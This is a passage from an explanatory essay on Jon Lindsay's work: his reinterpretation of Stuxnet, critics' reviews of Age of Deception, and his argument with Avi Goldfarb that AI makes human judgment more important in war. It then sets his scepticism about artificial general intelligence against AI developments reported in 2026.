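He has kept his earlier view of who can carry out such operations and how difficult they are, but he has changed his account of Stuxnet's purpose. In 2013 he judged it as cyber warfare and found that it had achieved little. His 2025 account treats it as covert diplomacy, in which an ally was as important as the enemy and the time gained mattered more than the number of broken centrifuges.

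The new reading fits the cyber commitment problem surprisingly well. The United States could not reveal the malware to Iran without losing it, but it could share the secret with Israel to show an impatient ally that it was doing something. The effect on Iran is harder to explain, since for much of the operation the Iranians did not know that anyone was sabotaging them. Israel's restraint is hard to attribute to Stuxnet alone, because Washington was also imposing sanctions and pressing Israel directly. That restraint did not last, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

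### The reviews of *Age of Deception*

Jason Healey of Columbia University, who has worked on cyber policy in the White House, found the Stuxnet chapter the most convincing part of the book. But in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, Healey (2026) thought Lindsay had tried to write two books at once. He admired the one about how states deceive each other but rejected the one about cybersecurity as a whole.

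Healey objected mainly to Lindsay's evidence. The four main cases all involve sophisticated state agencies, whereas most attackers try many targets and need only a few to be careless. Bletchley Park predates the internet, the chapter on the 2016 American election is largely about disinformation, and the one on China is partly about domestic censorship. That left Stuxnet as the only full case of hacking, and Healey compared relying on it to studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce.

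Ransomware shows the difference, because criminals who lock a victim's computers and demand payment have little reason to hide afterward. Lindsay gives ransomware fewer than 200 words and plays it down because one gang received only $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021. Healey counted more than 1,800 victims and $602 million in payments that year. He attributed its growth to cryptocurrency, which made ransoms easy to collect, rather than to better deception.

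Healey also thought Lindsay had neglected software flaws. The average time between the first report of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 2.6 days in 2026, while organisations still took about 243 days to install a fix. A new technology that helps attackers at once and defenders only months later gives attackers an advantage in the meantime, even if both sides eventually benefit equally.

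This is a serious problem for Lindsay's claim that technology gives neither side a general advantage. But some of Healey's figures support Lindsay's claim. In 2011 defenders took an average of 416 days to discover a break-in, and by 2025 they were discovering more than 60 per cent of break-ins within 30 days. Lindsay also acknowledges in the book that his cases lean towards states, as he says the most serious cyber conflict does. His theory fits spies better than criminals, who can profit without keeping a secret channel open.

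Stephen Hoover, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, raised other complaints in his Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *Age of Deception*. He wanted more practical advice on defence and a clearer line between cybersecurity and cyberwarfare. He also doubted Lindsay's claim that cybercrime is more common than cyberwarfare, because companies hide attacks and governments classify their operations. Government secrecy does make the comparison uncertain, but if companies are hiding crimes, there is more cybercrime than the records show, which supports Lindsay's claim.

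Hoover also called it inaccurate to describe cyberspace as an institution, and quoted the Pentagon's definition of it as a domain made up of networks and data. Lindsay does not appear to have answered either review in print, but he could easily answer this objection. Political scientists use "institution" to mean the rules and shared expectations that let people cooperate, and he thinks intruders exploit those.

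## Why does he think AI makes human judgment more important in war?

Lindsay and the Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb argue that AI makes one part of a decision easier, so the parts left to people become more valuable. Lindsay thinks the many writers who expect machines to replace soldiers and commanders, and to make war faster and harder to control, have the economics wrong. He and Goldfarb published the argument in a Brookings report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and at greater length in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in *International Security*. Lindsay has since taken it further on his own, most boldly in a 2025 essay in which he all but rules out a machine able to surpass people at everything.

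### The argument in steps

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data is information from the world. Prediction uses that data to fill in missing information. By this definition, a program that labels a photograph or translates a sentence is predicting, just as a weather model is. Judgment means deciding what matters or, in economists' terms, specifying the payoff of each outcome. Action carries out the choice, and its results supply new data.

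They explain the difference with an example about rain in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, their summary for general readers in The National Interest. An AI can predict from past weather whether rain is likely, but a person must decide whether avoiding the risk of getting wet is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, someone who minds getting wet five times as much as carrying the umbrella should take it, because 0.3 × 5 is more than 1. Someone who minds getting wet only twice as much should leave it at home, because 0.3 × 2 is less than 1. A better forecast would help both of them, but each would still have to judge how much they dislike getting wet.

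Machine learning has made prediction cheaper. When the price of one thing falls, demand grows for its complements, the things people use with it. If bread gets cheaper, for example, people buy more butter. The complements of prediction are good data and clear judgment. An organisation that can make far more predictions needs data for all of them, and it needs people to decide which ones to make and how to act on them.

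People can sometimes settle the judgment in advance and let a machine handle the whole decision. If a diagnosis always leads to the same treatment, a developer can write that treatment into the software and leave the doctor little to decide. This is harder for depression and diabetes, because the right treatment varies with the patient. In a 2022 news story about the article, Georgia Tech gave the example of the mining company Rio Tinto, whose self-driving trucks follow predictable routes and rarely need people unless they meet an obstacle or a closed road.

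War seldom offers such conditions. If a program searching drone video reports that a parked vehicle is 90 per cent likely to be a missile launcher, somebody has to decide whether 90 per cent is enough when the vehicle is next to a school, and whether destroying it would help to win the war. Commanders can settle part of this beforehand in rules of engagement, which Goldfarb and Lindsay also count as judgment. But the enemy hides and lies to spoil the data, and people on the same side often disagree about what they are fighting for and how much harm they may do.

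The 2020 report sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation risk, as in targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming, as in intelligence and planning | Human advantage, as in strategy and command |

Automation is risky when a machine has a clear goal but poor information. An autonomous weapon programmed to destroy enemy vehicles might fire on civilians or on its own side. Intelligence work usually involves plenty of data, but the meaning of that data shifts as the war or the mission changes, so people have to keep checking whether the machine's predictions still apply.

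A machine can also do well in a test and then fail against something simpler. In 2020 an AI system beat an F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted that this proved much because the program had become so used to complicated opponents that a simpler threat fooled it, as Hunter and Bowen (2023) noted in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*.

### More complicated armies and cleverer enemies

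Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armies that rely on AI to become more complicated, and their enemies to attack the data and judgment that make the AI useful.

In 1999 Charles Krulak, a US Marine general, wrote about the "strategic corporal", a low-ranking soldier whose choices in a tense place can have large political effects. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that with AI this corporal will also have to judge whether a prediction rests on reliable data, and reprogram the system when something unexpected happens. Civilian leaders will need to understand more of the technical detail, and officers will take part in more arguments about political goals. With so many people involved, decisions may stall, and nobody may feel responsible for them.

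Enemies have reason to corrupt the data that AI learns from and to spread disinformation. They may invent tactics that are new to the system, or put their forces where an attack would cause a scandal. If AI becomes good at solving one military problem, a clever opponent will create a different one. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect wars with AI to be longer and less decisive, while many others expect them to be quick.

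This second prediction is the stronger of the two because it requires only an enemy who can think, so it would hold even if the machines were excellent. But changing tactics also limits the enemy. An army that has to scatter and hide from automated sensors can no longer mass for an attack, and the side with the AI may count that as a success.

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Goldfarb and Lindsay pointed out in The National Interest that AI was being used mostly away from the battlefield. Intelligence agencies used it to sift satellite images and intercepted signals, and Microsoft had probably used it to detect Russian malware. In their view, it was helping Ukraine hold out and so prolonging the war. They also observed that almost everyone had overestimated Russia, and blamed Moscow's mistakes more on the isolation of its leaders than on poor data.

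In the same year, Lindsay told Georgia Tech that people interested in military AI should look at "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs" instead of killer robots. The 2026 war on Iran suggests he put too little emphasis on AI's role in the fighting. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, and according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), they used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble the forces for each strike. His table with Goldfarb does cover these uses, under intelligence and planning. The number of targets does not show whether hitting them served the purpose of the war, which he would call a question of judgment.

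### What business has and war lacks

Lindsay next argued, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), that AI has done so well in business because companies work inside stable institutions. A ride-sharing firm can automate its routes and bills because it has standardised maps, records of earlier trips and customers whose demands are predictable. War, by contrast, breaks out where no authority can make the parties keep their agreements. He concluded that the conditions that lead to war are mostly bad for AI.

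He tested this against a list from 2017 by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who had described eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning:

- The task has well-defined inputs and outputs.
- Large sets of digital examples exist, or people can create them.
- The goals are clear and so is the feedback.
- The task needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on common sense or wide knowledge.
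- Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
- Some error is acceptable, and nobody needs a provably correct answer.
- The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
- The task needs no special physical skill or mobility.

Lindsay thought war met only one of these conditions with any ease, the tolerance for error, and didn't meet even that one in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation. He found the condition about change ironic. If AI makes war faster, as its supporters expect, it will also make war change faster, which will make the systems work less well.

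He also revived an argument by David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas wrote that military software becomes reliable only after people repair it in use, and described programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile defence would have to work the first time, in a battle of 30 to 90 minutes, against decoys nobody had seen before. Although Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, Lindsay thought the warning still applied because the difficulty comes as much from the enemy as from the software.

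War always has some rules, though, and Lindsay expected AI to work best where war most resembles office work. He worried more about its use by police states. A regime that already watches its citizens has the data AI needs, and its leaders agree on their goal, which is to stay in power. He thought critics of killer robots might be neglecting this much more likely use.

Robots raise a further problem, because war is partly a contest over how much each side is willing to suffer. A side that sends machines reveals little about how much it would endure. An enemy who wants to find out may attack civilians instead, or drag out the war. Lindsay saw some evidence of this in American drone campaigns, citing a study of Pakistan by Erik Gartzke and James Igoe Walsh.

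In 2025 Lindsay turned from institutions to emotions with "Sing, Goddess, of the Wrath of AI", an essay that uses Homer's *Iliad* to describe what guides people in war. It appeared in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025). Achilles, the best Greek fighter, refuses to fight because his king has taken a captive woman from him. He returns in a rage after his closest friend is killed, executes unarmed Trojans and abuses the body of their champion, Hector. His new armour, made by the god of engineering, explains neither why he stopped fighting nor why he began again. Lindsay argues that the horrors of AI in battle will come more from the passions of the people who use it than from machines that disobey.

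In 2020, "judgment" meant specifying payoffs, which people can sometimes write down for a machine. In the Homer essay, the term is much broader and covers whatever makes life meaningful. It is easier to argue that machines lack this broader judgment, but harder to treat it as a military strength, because Achilles' judgment nearly loses the Greeks the war.

### Can judgment stay human?

In 2022, Lindsay told Georgia Tech that armies had automated action with precision weapons, then data collection with satellites, and were now automating prediction. He then raised the main difficulty with his own argument by asking "when are we going to automate judgment" and whether there were parts of it that nobody could automate. By November 2025 he treated the question as settled, writing that judgment was as much a human function as it had been in the Bronze Age.

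A machine might take over much of the work of judgment without having any values. If it had data on enough of a commander's past decisions, it could predict her next one. The goals would still be hers, but she would make fewer of the decisions. According to an essay published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, AI does make people more important at every level of command, but the line between machine prediction and human judgment will probably blur. A program that ranks targets already reflects someone's judgment about which targets matter most.

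Goldfarb and his *Prediction Machines* co-authors, Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, found that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". They also showed that in complicated settings, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends heavily on whether better prediction allows organisations to automate the decision. Lindsay thinks judgment is hardest in war, so the economics of complements cannot support his argument alone. Much of the support has to come from military history and from what he has seen in headquarters.

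Hunter and Bowen, who study international relations at the University of Leicester, are more sceptical of military AI than Lindsay is. They argue that command requires abduction, which means reasoning from a few clues to the most likely explanation, whereas machine learning generalises from many examples. They think more data and computing power cannot fix this limitation. Goldfarb and Lindsay, by contrast, attribute part of the problem to scarce data and see a useful role for AI in planning. In the Homer essay, Lindsay cited Hunter and Bowen to support his view that decisions about targets depend on context, but he did not discuss where they disagree with him.

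Others doubt that armies will use the judgment they need. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines an AI highlighting a single building when aircraft have only minutes of fuel left, so that there seems to be only one choice. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, warns that AI can produce plausible plans that hide where somebody still has to choose. If they are right, judgment could become both more valuable and less common. Lindsay similarly fears that officers who depend on AI will lose the habit of reading and thinking. His claim that people are becoming more important therefore describes a need that armies may not meet.

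There is also a legal reason to keep people in charge. Annett points out in *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* that the law and ethics of war hold people responsible, however fast the machines act. That would remain true even if a machine could judge as well as a general.

### "Approximately zero"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) took it to mean a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, and said the chance that it would appear in 2027, 2030 or 2041 was "approximately zero". He granted that machines would beat people at many specific tasks, as they already did at chess and Go.

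The title combines the study of the end of the world with the study of excrement. Lindsay thinks predictions of AGI often sound like religious prophecy, and that many are "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade, without concern for whether it is true. AI companies and defence contractors profit from the excitement. He also calls large language models "bullshit machines", because the same model will produce arguments that superintelligence is inevitable or that it is nonsense, depending on what the user requests.

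His deeper reason comes from another philosopher, John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks this is still true of language models, which cannot commit themselves to other people or to moral rules. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) take a related view in *On the Stochastic Nature and Abductive Appearance of Large Language Models*, that the models produce text from learned associations and only seem to reason towards the best explanation. By contrast, Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), expects AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade, and an immediate upheaval in strategy.

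Results from the year after Lindsay's essay count against his picture of language models. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026). In November three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, solving a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". A machine that only made up convincing arguments could not have done this. It may still not care whether a proof is correct,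 but chess programs beat people without caring about winning, so not caring is a poor reason to think that machines can't surpass people at cognitive work.

These results do less damage to his argument about war, because in mathematics the goal is clear and others can check the answer. People also chose the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026) that one model had received about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. Two of the limits that Lindsay took from Brynjolfsson and Mitchell now look out of date, since AI can follow long chains of reasoning and produce provably correct answers. The limits set by scarce data, disputed goals and rapid change come mostly from war itself, and a better model does not remove them. Parnas had said that he could not imagine a convincing proof that the missile-defence software was correct, or what such a proof would mean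 when nobody could specify what the software had to do. AI might now supply the proof, but somebody would still have to write the specification without knowing what the enemy would do.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are a more direct challenge. They often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, making many small choices along the way. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote that each prediction requires a human to decide on the payoffs, but one instruction can now cover thousands of predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay had allowed for this where people can define the goal in advance, though they expected such cases to be rare in war. Combat differs from programming because an enemy keeps changing the problem, and agents have not yet proved able to cope with that.

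Lindsay had also doubted that humans could leave the development of AI entirely to AI, calling it "a big if". Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People were still supervising, so his doubt stands for now, but Claude's share had grown quickly.

None of this meets his strict definition of AGI. But after a year like 2026, his estimate of "approximately zero" is far too confident for a date as distant as 2041, because it leaves almost no room for error.

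His financial warning has held up better. Lindsay wrote that AI was probably in the "mania phase" of a bubble, and that a sudden retreat from it could threaten global security more than any superintelligence. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to "Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month" (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). "Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year" (Reuters, November 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, as he had expected, and also about whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

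That is a steep fall in share prices, but not the financial crisis he feared. It also doesn't show that the technology had disappointed, since investors can lose a great deal of money on a technology that works, as many did on Victorian railways. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July, more than forecasters had expected by the end of the year.
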